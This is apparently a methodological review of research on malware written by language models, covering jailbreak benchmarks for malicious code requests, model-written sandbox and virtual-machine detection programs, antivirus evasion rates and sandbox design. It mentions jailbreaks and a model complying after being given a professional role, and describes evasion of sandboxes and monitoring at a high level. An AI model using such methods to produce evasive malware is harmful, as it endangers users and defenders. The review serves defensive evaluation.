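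MalwareBench shows signs of this problem. Its three judges gave refusal rates of 76% to 79% for o1-preview, but 40% to 81% for CodeGen-Multi, the smallest model tested. Small models often return incoherent text, and the judges apparently disagreed about whether that counts as a refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and jailbreak. MalwareBench's error rates combine all the models, so they cannot show whether its ranking of models is fair.

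Requests labeled forbidden may also be less harmful than the label suggests. In one set of 160 such requests, models answered between 31% and 52% without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two would clearly not, and the other seven were borderline.

A fair test of a jailbreak also compares it with repeating the request without the jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B, collecting 50 varied answers to each of the same 160 requests. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88% on this model, with about 50 attempts and a different judge. Most of the other jailbreaks stayed below 60%, so repetition could account for much of their apparent success.

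### From an answer to a working program

The judges in MalwareBench also scored the quality of each answer, from 1 for incoherent or irrelevant text to 4 for complete code that fulfils the request. Refusals scored 0, so dividing a model's average score by the share of requests it answered gives the average quality of its answers alone.

By this calculation, average quality for the 12 models tested both ways fell from about 3.7 on direct requests to 3.0 on jailbroken ones. It fell for every model, whichever of the three judges scored the jailbroken answers. With refusals included, the average score hardly changed, from 1.45 to 1.42, because the drop in quality offset the increase in the number of answers.

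There are two plausible reasons for the lower quality. A jailbreak may obscure the request so much that the model misunderstands it. Jailbreaks may also obtain answers to requests that models would otherwise refuse, which may be harder to fulfil. The results for Llama 3 8B suggest that the second reason does not fully explain the lower quality. The model refused about 54% of direct requests and 53% of jailbroken ones, but the average quality of its answers fell from 4.0 to 2.9. This evidence is only suggestive because the model may have answered different requests in the two tests.

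With the most successful of the eleven jailbreak methods, the 12 models' average score rose to 2.23, refusals included. The average across all methods therefore understates what an attacker could get by trying several and keeping the best.

These quality scores also rely on a judge that reads the code without running it. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three judges, matched the experts on both refusal and exact quality score for only 68% of the 300 answers. Even an expert reading the code may overlook a mistake that stops a program from working. Some jailbreaks make judging errors worse by confusing the model into producing nonsense, which common judges can mistake for a harmful answer, as Chouldechova and colleagues note.

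JAWS-Bench, another of the sets in Young and Moody's review, also checks whether the code runs. It gives 182 requests from RMCBench to coding agents, which are models that can use tools and work through a task in several steps. Young and Moody report that the agents accepted 61% of the requests on average, and that 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. If both percentages refer to all requests, fewer than half of the accepted ones produced a program that ran. JAWS-Bench checks whether the agent complies, whether the attack succeeds, and whether the code has correct syntax and runs, but not whether a sandbox or another security product would detect the program.

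## Experiments that run model-written code in sandboxes

The security company Netskope and a research group at Yokohama National University have both run evasion code written by language models. Netskope's scripts only had to recognise a virtual machine. The Yokohama programs had to run a harmless payload on a user's computer and withhold it in a sandbox, which is much closer to what an attacker needs.

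### Recognising a virtual machine

Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) concerns malware that would contain very little harmful code and request the rest from a language model during the attack. A scanner would find little in such a file, but the malware would depend on code that no person had checked, so Netskope measured how often a model's code works as intended.

The researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, older OpenAI models, write scripts that report whether they are running on a virtual machine. They tested the scripts on a desktop virtual machine, a cloud desktop (a virtual machine in a data centre, used over the internet) and a physical computer. A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer.

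| Machine | GPT-4 | 95% interval | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop virtual machine | 10 of 20 | 30–70% | 12 of 20 | 39–78% |
| Cloud desktop | 3 of 20 | 5–36% | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |
| Physical computer | 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 18 of 20 | 70–97% |

These are Wilson intervals, which treat the 20 results as independent. Netskope does not say how similar the scripts were, and if most of them relied on the same method, the true margins are wider. Even if the results are independent, the counts are not enough to tell which model is better. Both models did clearly worse on the cloud desktop than on the desktop virtual machine, so the machine affected the results more than the model did.

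The high scores on the physical computer are weak evidence that the scripts can detect virtual machines, because a script that always answered "not virtual" would pass there every time and fail on both virtual machines. A useful script has to answer differently on virtual and physical machines, but these scripts' answers on the cloud desktop hardly differed from those on the physical computer. GPT-4's scripts answered "virtual" in 3 of 20 cases on the cloud desktop and at most 2 of 20 on the physical computer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's did so in 2 of 20 cases on the cloud desktop and at most 2 of 20 on the physical computer. The physical computer's figures are upper limits because some of the failures there may have been crashes.

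In a preliminary test with GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, 18 of 20 scripts passed on the cloud desktop (70–97%), compared with 3 of 20 for GPT-4. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 probably wrote better scripts, but the published count does not prove that they could tell a virtual machine from a physical one. Netskope published no GPT-5 result for the physical computer, and a script that always answered "virtual" would have passed on the cloud desktop every time.

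Netskope concluded that code from the two older models was too unreliable for attackers to use. That conclusion is reasonable for malware that has to run whatever the model returns during an attack. It is less convincing for attackers who write malware in advance, because they can test several scripts and keep one that works. If each script has a 15% chance of working and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one working script about 80% of the time.

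Netskope also asked each model for a script that would shut down security software. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied, and GPT-4 refused until the researchers gave it a professional role. GPT-5 returned a "safer" script that did not do what the researchers had asked. A single request is weak evidence of how often a model refuses, but GPT-5's response illustrates a possible problem with the refusal tests in the previous section, because a judge could easily label it as an answer even though it would be useless to an attacker.

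### Recognition and escape

To evade analysis, a program that detects a virtual machine must still withhold its payload there and run it on the victim's computer. A sandbox may also flag the check itself. Netskope tested none of this, and no sandbox gave a verdict on its scripts.

A real sandbox could also be easier or harder to recognise than Netskope's test machines, depending on how well its operator had disguised it.

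The cloud desktop is a strange target for this kind of test because people do real work on them. Malware that recognised one and stayed inactive would miss a real victim, yet Netskope's rule counts this as a pass. GPT-4's frequent failure to recognise one could even help an attacker who wants to reach companies with cloud desktops, provided the script did not crash. Maffia and colleagues suspected that real malware had, for a similar reason, become less likely to check for virtual machines.

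### Programs that withhold a payload

The Yokohama group (Nguyen, Matsuzawa and colleagues) tested whole programs in their 2026 poster. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, descriptions of 20 evasion techniques from a public catalogue by the security company Check Point, and it wrote several code variants of each technique. They inserted each variant into a template that ran a harmless payload on a user's computer but stopped the program in a sandbox.

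The experiment produced 105 programs that compiled. The researchers ran them on user machines and in five commercial sandboxes. They counted a program as successful if its payload ran on a user machine but failed to run in at least one sandbox, and 61 of the 105 (58%) did so.

The control run on a user machine keeps broken programs out of the 61, but the 105 may still include some. The poster does not report how the other 44 programs failed. Some may have run their payload in all five sandboxes, and others may not have worked anywhere. The success rate among working programs could therefore be anywhere from 58% (if all 105 worked) to 100% (if all 44 failures were broken). The rate per request is also unknown, because the poster does not report how often GPT-4o refused or how many programs failed to compile.

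Of the 105 programs, 61 evaded at least one of the five sandboxes, but counting them this way may make the sandboxes look worse than they were. The average sandbox missed 12% of the programs if each of the 61 evaded exactly one sandbox, and 58% if each evaded all five. If the sandboxes missed programs independently and at equal rates, each missed about 16%. The poster gives no separate results for the five sandboxes, so the average could lie anywhere from 12% to 58%.

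The Wilson interval for 61 successes in 105 programs is about 49% to 67% if every program is an independent test. But there were only 20 techniques, with about five programs for each, and programs using the same technique probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, a similar success rate would mean that about 12 of 20 techniques worked, with an interval of 39% to 78%. The poster does not report how many techniques produced at least one successful program.

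GPT-4o's task was fairly narrow. Check Point had already published the ideas, and the researchers supplied the part of the program that acted on the result of each check. The 58% therefore measures how well GPT-4o could turn a published description into working code, not whether it could invent a technique or write a complete piece of malware. It also does not measure uplift, since the researchers did not ask programmers without a model to do the same task.

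### The comparison with Pafish

Nguyen and colleagues also compared their 61 successful programs with 61 from Pafish, a well-known public tool for testing whether a program can recognise a sandbox. They ran both sets in three versions of CAPE, an open-source sandbox: a default installation, the version on VirusTotal, and one they had updated using GPT-4o. They then counted how many programs each version could analyse despite their evasion.

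| Sandbox | Generated programs analysed | Pafish programs analysed | All programs analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE on VirusTotal | 23 of 61 | 54 of 61 | 77 of 122 (63%) |
| Default CAPE | 24 of 61 | 55 of 61 | 79 of 122 (65%) |
| CAPE after the updates | 52 of 61 | 58 of 61 | 110 of 122 (90%) |

In the default version, 37 generated programs (61%) evaded analysis, against six from Pafish (10%). The researchers had already discarded every generated program that failed to evade a commercial sandbox, but they did not filter the Pafish programs this way. Many sandboxes have similar weaknesses, so a program that evades one is more likely than average to evade another. The difference in rates therefore does not show that GPT-4o writes much better evasive programs than the people behind Pafish.

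Suppose CAPE would have analysed all 44 discarded programs. The evasion rate for the generated programs would then be 37 of 105, or 35%. This is the lowest the rate could be, and it is still well above 10%, so discarding those programs cannot alone explain the gap.

The two sets also contain different kinds of evasion. More than half of the Pafish programs (33 of 61) fall outside the five categories in the generated set, and default CAPE analysed all 33. Of the 28 Pafish programs in the shared categories, six (21%) evaded CAPE, compared with 35% of the generated programs. The samples are too small to establish that these rates differ. The interval for the difference runs from a rate 6 percentage points higher for Pafish to one 29 points higher for the generated programs.

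That calculation assumes the least favourable case for the generated programs, so the real difference may be larger. Even so, Pafish is a weak stand-in for human skill. It is a public tool that sandbox developers can use to find and fix weaknesses, so CAPE may have done well because its developers already knew it. A better comparison would have programmers write new programs from the same 20 descriptions and put both sets through the same filter.

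The figures for individual categories also call for some caution. The categories of generated programs add up to 61 in the paper's table but 50 in the chart on the accompanying poster. Most of the difference is in programs that look for signs of past use, which number 25 in the table and 15 in the chart.

### Using the model to repair the sandbox

The main purpose of the research was to update CAPE. GPT-4o analyzed the source code of the 43 programs that had evaded the default version, identified what each one checked, and wrote changes to the sandbox. Some changes were instructions for a person to follow, some were scripts that altered the machine's settings, and others intercepted a program's requests to the operating system and changed the replies.

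The people who applied the instructions had to follow them as written, within a time limit and without looking anything up. Otherwise, a skilled operator could have fixed the model's mistakes and made the updates look better than they were.

After the updates, CAPE could analyse 31 of the 43 programs it had missed, which raised the total from 79 to 110 of 122. The 90% in the table includes the 79 programs that never needed an update, so 72% (31 of 43) is a better measure of how well the updates worked.

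GPT-4o was most successful with programs that looked for signs of past use, fixing 16 of 17. It fixed only 8 of the 15 programs that checked the system environment, partly because it got details of Windows wrong. It also failed to fix the one timing-based program that needed repair.

These repairs provide some evidence that the original evasions were genuine. In 28 cases, a generated program that had not run its payload in CAPE ran it after a change aimed at its evasive check. This change would probably not have helped if the program had failed because of a missing component or a random crash.

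The test is much weaker evidence of how the updated sandbox would handle new malware, because the researchers tested the updates on the same programs that GPT-4o had read when writing them. A change could succeed by fixing one exact check and nothing else. The researchers could have tested for this by withholding some techniques from GPT-4o and then testing the updates only on those. Withholding a few variants of each technique would have been a weaker but still useful test.

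Defenders rarely have the source code of real malware, although Nguyen and colleagues designed the system to be extended later to compiled programs. Changes that fool malware might also disrupt ordinary software, and the poster reports no test on harmless programs. The researchers list real malware as future work.

### A larger collection of programs

The same group followed the poster with a much larger set of test programs. In *LLM-Based Generation of Proof-of-Concept Code for Evading Sandbox Analysis*, Matsuzawa, Higashi and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model write 4,508 programs and kept 1,520. In one commercial sandbox, 593 of the 1,520 (39.0%) correctly identified the machine as a sandbox. Under the same conditions, 56 of 246 programs from existing test tools (22.8%) did so.

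This rate is easier to interpret than the poster's 58% because it comes from a single sandbox, and the larger sample narrows the margin of error. If the programs were independent, the intervals would be about 37% to 41% for the generated set and 18% to 28% for the existing tools. The programs are not fully independent, however, because the model wrote several versions of each technique. It also rewrote programs from existing tools, so the comparison is partly between old programs and new versions of the same ideas.

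Selection is again the main difficulty. Programs stayed in the collection only if they compiled, ran correctly and passed a test of their evasive behaviour. In the Japanese version of their abstract, Matsuzawa and colleagues say this last test required a certain level of evasion performance. The 593 successes are 39% of the programs that passed all three tests but only 13% of the programs the model wrote.

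A fair comparison with the existing tools would use every generated program that compiled and ran correctly as the denominator. The 39% excludes working programs that were poor at evasion, while the 13% includes programs that did not compile. Assuming the programs removed by the last test would not have recognised the commercial sandbox, the generated set would have done worse than the existing tools if more than about 2,600 programs compiled and ran correctly, and better if fewer did.

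This matters less for the collection's intended use. A company looking for weaknesses in its sandbox needs working programs that cover many techniques, and it has good reason to discard the rest. It would find 593 programs that detect a sandbox more useful than 56, whatever share of the model's output they make up.

### Newer models

The poster's model, GPT-4o, is two numbered generations behind GPT-6, which is covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Netskope's full results come from GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its preliminary test used GPT-5, which is one generation behind. The jump from 3 to 18 passes on the cloud desktop suggests that results for older models can be a poor guide to newer ones.

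Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, has published results for more recent models on a related skill. Its evasion tasks require a model to act on a computer without monitoring software such as EDR detecting it. Irregular counts an attempt as a success if the model obtains a secret string hidden in the test environment, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer.

The table gives OpenAI models' average success rates on short tasks in three areas. The results come from two rounds of testing, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

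| Round and model | Evasion | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Simulated network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier round, GPT-5.5 | 54% | 92% | 100% |
| Earlier round, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 91% | 98% |
| Later round, GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 85% | 94% |
| Later round, GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 100% | 100% |

The evasion scores barely differ between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score changed by five points between rounds, which is more than the gap between any two models in the same round. Other abilities improved sharply over the same period. In the later round, GPT-6 Astra broke into real software and hardware in 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average success on long, multi-stage attacks was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

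These results are too limited to show whether models have stopped getting better at evasion. Irregular used only 22 short tasks across all three areas, so each evasion score covers only a few. The average also doesn't show whether a model can solve a task given repeated attempts. In the earlier round, GPT-5.6 Sol solved every task at least once, including the evasion tasks, despite its average of 56%. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once, and the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks, because it had a perfect score in the other two areas.

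These scores differ from sandbox bypass rates because a model working on a monitored computer can change its approach after seeing what happens, while a program in a sandbox can only follow the instructions already written into it. The earlier round also tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the misuse safeguards that OpenAI adds before release, so its results show what the model can do, not how often it would agree to help.

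In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026), researchers tested whether newer models can write working attack code by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 payloads for a multi-stage attack. An automated system checked each payload, and the cost was less than $0.73 per payload that passed. At that price, an attacker could afford to discard many failures, so the unreliability that Netskope found in older models is less of an obstacle. The researchers also tested seven small models that run on a user's own computer. Only the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was usable, but many downloadable models are far larger.

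The researchers had asked Claude to vary the code, and it did so superficially. When they grouped the payloads by structure, more than 88% were too unusual to fit into any group. But when they compared what the code does, they could not tell the variants apart in three of the four stages of the attack. A single static rule also detected all 200. Anyone who ran a similar set of programs in a sandbox could end up testing the same few behaviors repeatedly.

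## Studies that use antivirus scans instead of sandboxes

Many published "evasion rates" for model-written malware come from antivirus scans, not sandboxes, partly because scans are more convenient. A researcher can submit files to VirusTotal automatically and, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*, get results from over 70 scanners. A sandbox test like those in the previous section also needs control runs and a payload whose activity the researchers can recognise.

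The headline figures are hard to compare because the studies measure evasion differently. SC Magazine UK's *LLM Could Generate Thousands of Malware Variants* reported that rewritten scripts evaded detection in 88% of tests, but the detectors were machine-learning classifiers. *LLMalMorph* (2025) produced 618 variants of ten malware programs, and antivirus detection typically fell by 10–15%. Between 59% and 83% of VirusTotal's engines had flagged each original, so many engines would still catch the variants after a fall of that size. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Botacin with 4,820 variants. Between 4 and 55 VirusTotal engines flagged each variant, so the lowest count is a poor guide to the typical one.

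### What an engine count measures

VirusTotal only reports the verdicts of antivirus companies. It objected to people using the service to compare antivirus products in a 2007 post, which it republished because people were still doing so (VirusTotal, 2012). The service runs command-line versions of the engines, which may lack the desktop products' behavioural analysis, so a company's desktop product may stop a program that its engine on VirusTotal misses. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) likewise warns that a low detection count does not mean a product would let the malware run.

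VirusTotal scans can also overstate detection. According to VirusTotal's current documentation, companies very often configure their engines specially for the service, for example with stricter rules or signatures still in testing. An engine there may flag a file that the commercial version misses, so the count is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what customers' products would catch.

Engine verdicts are also separate from sandbox results. VirusTotal sells a private service that runs static and dynamic analysis on a file but provides no antivirus verdicts. When a paper reports that no engine flagged a file, a sandbox may still have recorded what the program did.

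Scan results are useful where defenders depend on static analysis. For this reason, Jeon, Lim and Hur studied model-rewritten malware for internet-connected devices in their October 2026 conference talk, *Tracing the bloodline of LLM-driven polymorphic malware*.

### MalGEN's 45.71%

*MalGEN* (Saha and Shukla, 2025) is the largest of these studies to start from descriptions of attacks rather than existing malware. Saha and Shukla gave 120 descriptions to eight small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and asked each model for a Windows and a Linux version. The 1,920 attempts produced 977 executable files, of which 45.71% were not flagged by any engine on VirusTotal.

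That percentage is the average of the eight models' rates. The individual rates imply that 447 of 977 files went unflagged, which is almost the same percentage, but those 447 files are only 23% of all attempts. The paper doesn't report checking whether each file did what its description asked, so neither percentage is a rate for working programs.

A file counts as unflagged here only if every one of the more than 75 engines misses it, so 45.71% is an "all" rate in the sense used earlier. On average, 4.7% of the engines flagged a given file, so the average engine missed about 95% of the files. If 75 engines had missed files independently at that rate, only about 3% of the files would have escaped them all. The actual share was much higher because the detections were concentrated on the same files. A report on the same scans could therefore give a headline rate of 95%, 46% or 23%.

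If the 977 files were independent tests, the Wilson interval for the 46% would be about 43% to 49%. But they came from only 120 descriptions, and if all the programs from one description had the same scan result, the interval would be about 37% to 55%. The eight models' rates are some evidence of this clustering, because they all lie between 43% and 48%, and the rates of eight independent groups of this size would usually vary more by chance. The same descriptions probably tended to produce unflagged files whichever model wrote the code.

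### What the sandbox recorded

Saha and Shukla also ran the files in Cuckoo, an open-source sandbox. Every file showed behavior matching at least three of the broad attacker aims that MITRE ATT&CK lists, such as gathering information about a computer. The unflagged files were therefore active in the sandbox, so the 45.71% cannot be a sandbox bypass rate.

The researchers then tested whether classifiers could recognise the programs from their sandbox logs. They trained seven classifiers on public logs from 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious programs for each operating system, setting aside a fifth of the logs for an ordinary test. They then applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the generated samples.

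| Measure, range over seven classifiers | Ordinary test data | Test on generated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Programs classified correctly (accuracy) | 85–94% | 65–78% |
| Malware caught (recall) | 84–93% | 63–76% |
| Flagged programs that were malware (precision) | 86–95% | 67–80% |
| Harmless programs flagged (calculated) | 5–14% | 19–31% |

The precision figures show that the second test included harmless programs. In a test with nothing but malware, every flag would be correct and precision would be 100%. The paper never describes these harmless programs, but the other scores reveal roughly how many there were. If *m* is the share of malware in the test, *R* the recall and *P* the precision, the wrong answers consist of missed malware and false alarms:

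1 − accuracy = *m* × ((1 − *R*) + *R* × (1 − *P*)/*P*).

The best classifier had an accuracy of 78%, a recall of 76% and a precision of 80%, which gives an *m* of 51%. The results for the other six classifiers give 50% or 51%. So about half of the programs in the second test were harmless, and the last row of the table assumes exactly half in both tests.

Accuracy combines results for malicious and benign samples, so recall is the better measure of how often malware evaded detection. The best classifier missed 24% of the generated malware, compared with 7% of ordinary malware.

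The classifiers also misflagged harmless programs more often, with the best one's false alarm rate rising from about 5% to 19%. This rate would have stayed the same if Saha and Shukla had reused the harmless logs from the first test, so the second test must have used different ones. Some of the classifiers' difficulty may therefore come from unfamiliar logs rather than from anything specific to model-written malware. Kaya and colleagues found a much larger loss when they moved detectors from sandbox logs to logs from real computers.

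The paper does not report how many of the 447 files unflagged on VirusTotal the classifiers caught, but its figures imply a minimum if the second test included all 977 files. In that case, the best classifier missed about 234 files. Even if all of those were among the 447, it caught the other 213, or 48%. This suggests that the logs contained information the scanners had missed or never looked for. However, the classifier also flagged a fifth of harmless programs, too many for a security company to sell it, so the result does not predict how a commercial product would perform.

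### What an unflagged file can mean

An unflagged file may be a real threat that the engines missed, a program too new for them to recognize, or a program that does little harm.

Saha and Shukla argue against the last possibility because the files combined several malicious behaviours. But the most common behaviours included reading system information and listing files, which backup software also does. An automated tool found signs of ransomware in 33% of the samples and of scanning in 67%, and scanning alone does not necessarily cause damage. The sandboxes also had no network connection, so a program meant to send out stolen data could not have done so. Some of the 447 files may be dangerous and others nearly harmless, but the published results don't show which are which.

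An older experiment has better evidence on novelty. In *Impact of ChatGPT Assisted Polymorphic Malware on Antivirus Detection*, Huang, Pa Pa and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite four small test programs 100 times each. The programs were a worm (which spreads between computers), ransomware, a keylogger (which records typing) and "fileless" malware (which runs inside another program's memory). Of the 400 rewrites, 211 compiled and still did what the original did. They divided 160 of these into two groups of 80 and tested them on six installed antivirus products. The last column of the table covers the first group's first week.

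| Test program | VirusTotal engines that flagged the original | Rewrites that worked | Products whose scans flagged any rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 38 of 72 | 58 of 100 | 3 of 6 |
| Ransomware | 6 of 72 | 51 of 100 | 0 of 6 |
| Keylogger | 12 of 72 | 46 of 100 | 0 of 6 |
| Fileless malware | 7 of 72 | 56 of 100 | 2 of 6 |

Most antivirus engines already missed all the original programs except the worm. When the researchers first uploaded the four rewrites to VirusTotal, at most ten engines flagged each one. That is a clear drop for the worm but not for the other three. Judging whether rewriting helped a program evade detection therefore requires the original's count as well.

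About three months after that upload, Huang and colleagues tested the first group again. Five of the six products now flagged keylogger rewrites, which none had flagged before. On VirusTotal, more than half of the worm rewrites now had 35 to 40 detections.

The second group, which the researchers had not yet uploaded, served as a rough control. Two products recognised some of its keyloggers on the first day, so what the companies had learned from the first group partly carried over to files they had never seen. Once the researchers uploaded the second group, all six products flagged more of its keyloggers within days. Huang and colleagues conclude that antivirus companies learn from VirusTotal, which fits VirusTotal's statement that it shares results with its partners for this purpose.

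Scan results from the first day therefore partly reflect how new a file is, and scanners would also be more likely to miss a new program written by a person. MalGEN has no human-written comparison set and reports no later scans, so its 45.71% does not show how much using a language model helps malware evade detection. Later scans would help identify files that were missed only because they were new, although agreement among companies that learn from one another's verdicts is not independent confirmation.

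The ransomware results show most directly that dynamic analysis can catch malware that a scan misses. In the first week, no product's scan flagged any of the first group's 20 ransomware rewrites, but three of the four products that monitor running programs caught all 20 when the researchers ran them. At least 40 of the group's 80 programs (all the ransomware and all the keyloggers) escaped every product's scan. Including behaviour monitoring lowers that minimum to 20. The keyloggers escaped both kinds of detection that week, so running a program does not guarantee that a product will recognise it.

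### The 38% figure

Saha and Shukla give another rate for this line of work, reporting that about 38% of the samples evaded antivirus detection, and cite a two-page conference paper by Huang, Pa Pa and Yoshioka (2024), *Exploring the Impact of LLM Assisted Malware Variants on Anti-Virus Detection*. The longer Japanese report, which appears to describe the same experiment, does not contain the figure.

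A rate of 38% would mean about 152 of the 400 rewrites, 80 of the 211 that worked, or 61 of the 160 that the researchers tested. The last is the most plausible, since 189 rewrites never became working programs and the longer report describes no antivirus test for another 51. Jelodar and colleagues also describe the experiment as a test of 160 variants on six products. It is still unclear what counted as success. The 38% could refer to scans alone or include behaviour monitoring, and it could require one product or all six to miss a file. It could also come from any of several dates, which matters because two products that flagged worm rewrites at the start of the first week had stopped doing so by the sixth day.

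## How much the result depends on the sandbox

A bypass rate depends as much on the sandbox as on the programs tested in it. *What Malware Actually Does* (Andam, Grant and Kaabouch, 2026) reports usable logs from 36 of 40 samples (90%) of Formbook, a family of malware that steals information. Alrawi and colleagues ran 200 Formbook samples in a carefully prepared sandbox, and only 26.5% contacted a malicious server. The two studies used different samples, sandboxes and tests of activity. Andam and colleagues accepted a log if the program had called at least two different Windows functions, which is much easier than reaching a server.

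### Machine, monitoring, time and appearance

A sandbox can run malware on an emulated, virtual or physical machine. An emulator imitates the whole computer in software, including the processor, while a virtual machine uses the real processor under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Both are easy to copy and modify, but they imitate hardware imperfectly, and malware can look for the flaws. A physical machine has no such flaws but is harder to use on a large scale. Of the 84 papers that Alrawi and colleagues reviewed, 38 studied the behaviour of known malware, and all of these used emulated or virtual machines. Their results therefore omit any behaviour that the samples show only on physical machines.

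Monitoring tools inside the machine can easily record which program opened which file, but malware can detect or bypass them. Tools outside the machine monitor it through the hypervisor or record its network traffic. They are harder to detect but capture less context, since a traffic recording does not show which program sent the traffic. Physical machines have no hypervisor, which limits the monitoring, and some malware evades the remaining tools. A physical machine may therefore record less of the malware's behavior than a well-monitored virtual one.

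Run lengths in the reviewed papers ranged from 200 milliseconds to seven days. Alrawi and colleagues recommend starting with two minutes and then testing other lengths. One team simulated a much longer run by saving the machine's state after two minutes, resuming it the next day, and repeating this for 33 to 88 days. In fewer than a fifth of the 38 papers on known malware, researchers ran samples more than once. Researchers who repeat runs need a rule for combining the results, because a program that is active in one run out of three could count as either caught or evasive.

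The last choice is how much the machine looks like one that someone uses, but only about a quarter of the 38 papers reported customising the machine in any way.

### The experiment with two sandboxes

Alrawi and colleagues tested their own advice by setting up one sandbox to follow it and leaving another at its default settings, apart from the changes needed to run malware. They installed 18 ordinary programs in the first sandbox, added 280 fake documents and imitated a user. They ran 1,471 samples from eight families in both sandboxes for up to two minutes each, and looked for traces each family was known to leave.

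| Type of trace | Samples leaving it in the prepared sandbox, compared with the default one |
|---|---|
| Files | 1.6 times as many |
| Network contacts | 4.5 times as many |
| Entries in the registry, where Windows stores settings | 4.6 times as many |
| Mutexes, markers that stop a second copy from running | 11.3 times as many |

Six of the families normally create mutexes, but in the default sandbox only two did, in 10.67% and 14.29% of their samples. If the average gives each of the six families equal weight, an increase of 11.3 times means that the share of samples creating a mutex rose from about 4% to about 47%. A bypass rate based on mutexes would therefore have fallen only from about 96% to about 53%. Even that rate would overstate evasion, because some samples crashed and others may have been variants that never create a mutex.

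The experiment also cannot show which part of the advice helped. The prepared sandbox was VMRay, a commercial product that can monitor from outside the machine, and the default one was the open-source Cuckoo. The gains could have come from the fake documents, the monitoring or some other difference between the products. Running VMRay with and without the documents would have isolated the effect of the documents.

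Recording more activity does not always mean a better result. For a family called Neutrino, the default sandbox recorded more file activity than the prepared one, but inspection showed that this activity was part of the malware's defence against analysis. Researchers who only counted events would have wrongly concluded that the default sandbox had revealed more of the malware's behaviour.

### Inactive samples in a single sandbox

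Andam and colleagues ran 6,835 malware samples from 37 families in one version of CAPE, the open-source sandbox also used in the Yokohama experiment. Only 1,793 (26%) produced a usable log, and the share varied widely between families.

| Family | Samples with a usable log | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vidar | 61 of 65 | 94% |
| XWorm | 51 of 76 | 67% |
| AsyncRAT | 91 of 244 | 37% |
| DCRat | 73 of 263 | 28% |
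| Phorpiex | 0 of 200 | 0% |

The mix of malware families could change a bypass rate from almost 0% to 100%, even with the same sandbox. The researchers report that Phorpiex stopped within seconds, after briefly checking its environment, which suggests evasion.

But only 723 of the 1,212 harmless programs in the same experiment (60%) produced a usable log, although harmless software rarely has a reason to hide from a sandbox. Some of the programs were installers, which may have been waiting for someone to click a button. The 40% failure rate cannot be applied directly to malware, but it is too high to treat all 5,042 inactive malware samples as evasive.

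### When "bypass" means success for the defender

So far, "bypass" has meant that a program escaped analysis. Some researchers use the word for the opposite result, in which the defender gets past the malware's evasion. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) reports a "bypass success rate" of 79% in this second sense, meaning that its system, ABLE, exposed new behaviour in 264 of 334 real malware samples.

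ABLE first runs a sample at least four times without interfering. It uses as its baseline the run that triggered the most behavioural signatures, which are the sandbox's descriptions of notable actions. A language model then reads a record of the instructions that led the program to stop early and writes a rule for where the sandbox should intervene, for example by skipping a check. Another part of the system corrects formatting errors in the rule or sends it back to the model.

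The sandbox then runs the sample again with the rule in place. An attempt succeeds if the rule matches the program's code, at least one signature absent from the baseline appears, and the program does not crash. If the attempt fails, the model receives the reason (no match, no new signature, or a crash) and uses it to write another rule. Each sample gets up to three rounds.

The feedback raised ABLE's successes from 186 samples in the first round to 251 by the second and 264 (79%) by the third. Sui and colleagues used four small open-weight models with four prompt styles each, and the 264 combines all 16 pairings. The best single pairing succeeded with only 92 samples (27.5%). A company that ran only one pairing should expect a result closer to 27.5% than to 79%.

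Combining so many attempts also makes chance results more likely. The experiment required 13,778 sandbox runs, or about 41 per sample. Malware does not behave identically every time, so a signature can be new simply because it did not appear in the baseline run. If this happened in 2% of runs, regardless of the rule, about 55% of samples would show a new signature in at least one of 40 runs. Requiring the rule to match reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a rule can match without having any useful effect. A better control would have repeated the runs with rules that matched the code but changed nothing.

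A new signature is also weaker evidence than a payload that runs. The most common new signature, found in 109 samples, was a routine query about the computer's settings, which CAPE classes as informational. Several others were signs of evasion. Some successes were clearly valuable, such as a sample whose network activity appeared only after ABLE intervened. But the 79% counts samples that showed anything more, and some of them may still have been hiding their payloads.

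Sui and colleagues also report that ABLE identified 47% more malware families than the best existing sandbox. This figure comes from a table that counts matches between samples and families, 712 for ABLE and 484 for the other sandbox. ABLE matched 240 samples to one family and 198 to another, so at least 104 of the 334 samples received both labels. Without an independent list of the correct families, nobody can tell how many of the additional matches are right.

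The remaining 70 samples (21%) can't be used to estimate an evasion rate for malware in general, because Sui and colleagues selected all 334 samples after other tools had reported signs of evasion. ABLE may also have failed on some of the 70 because its rules were poor.

### Why public checks evade so rarely

In a separate test, Sui and colleagues ran 228 checks from al-khaser, a public tool for testing sandboxes, in four sandboxes, and 17 of the checks (7%) evaded at least one. In the Yokohama poster, 61 of 105 model-written programs (58%) evaded at least one of five sandboxes. The poster's one extra sandbox is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

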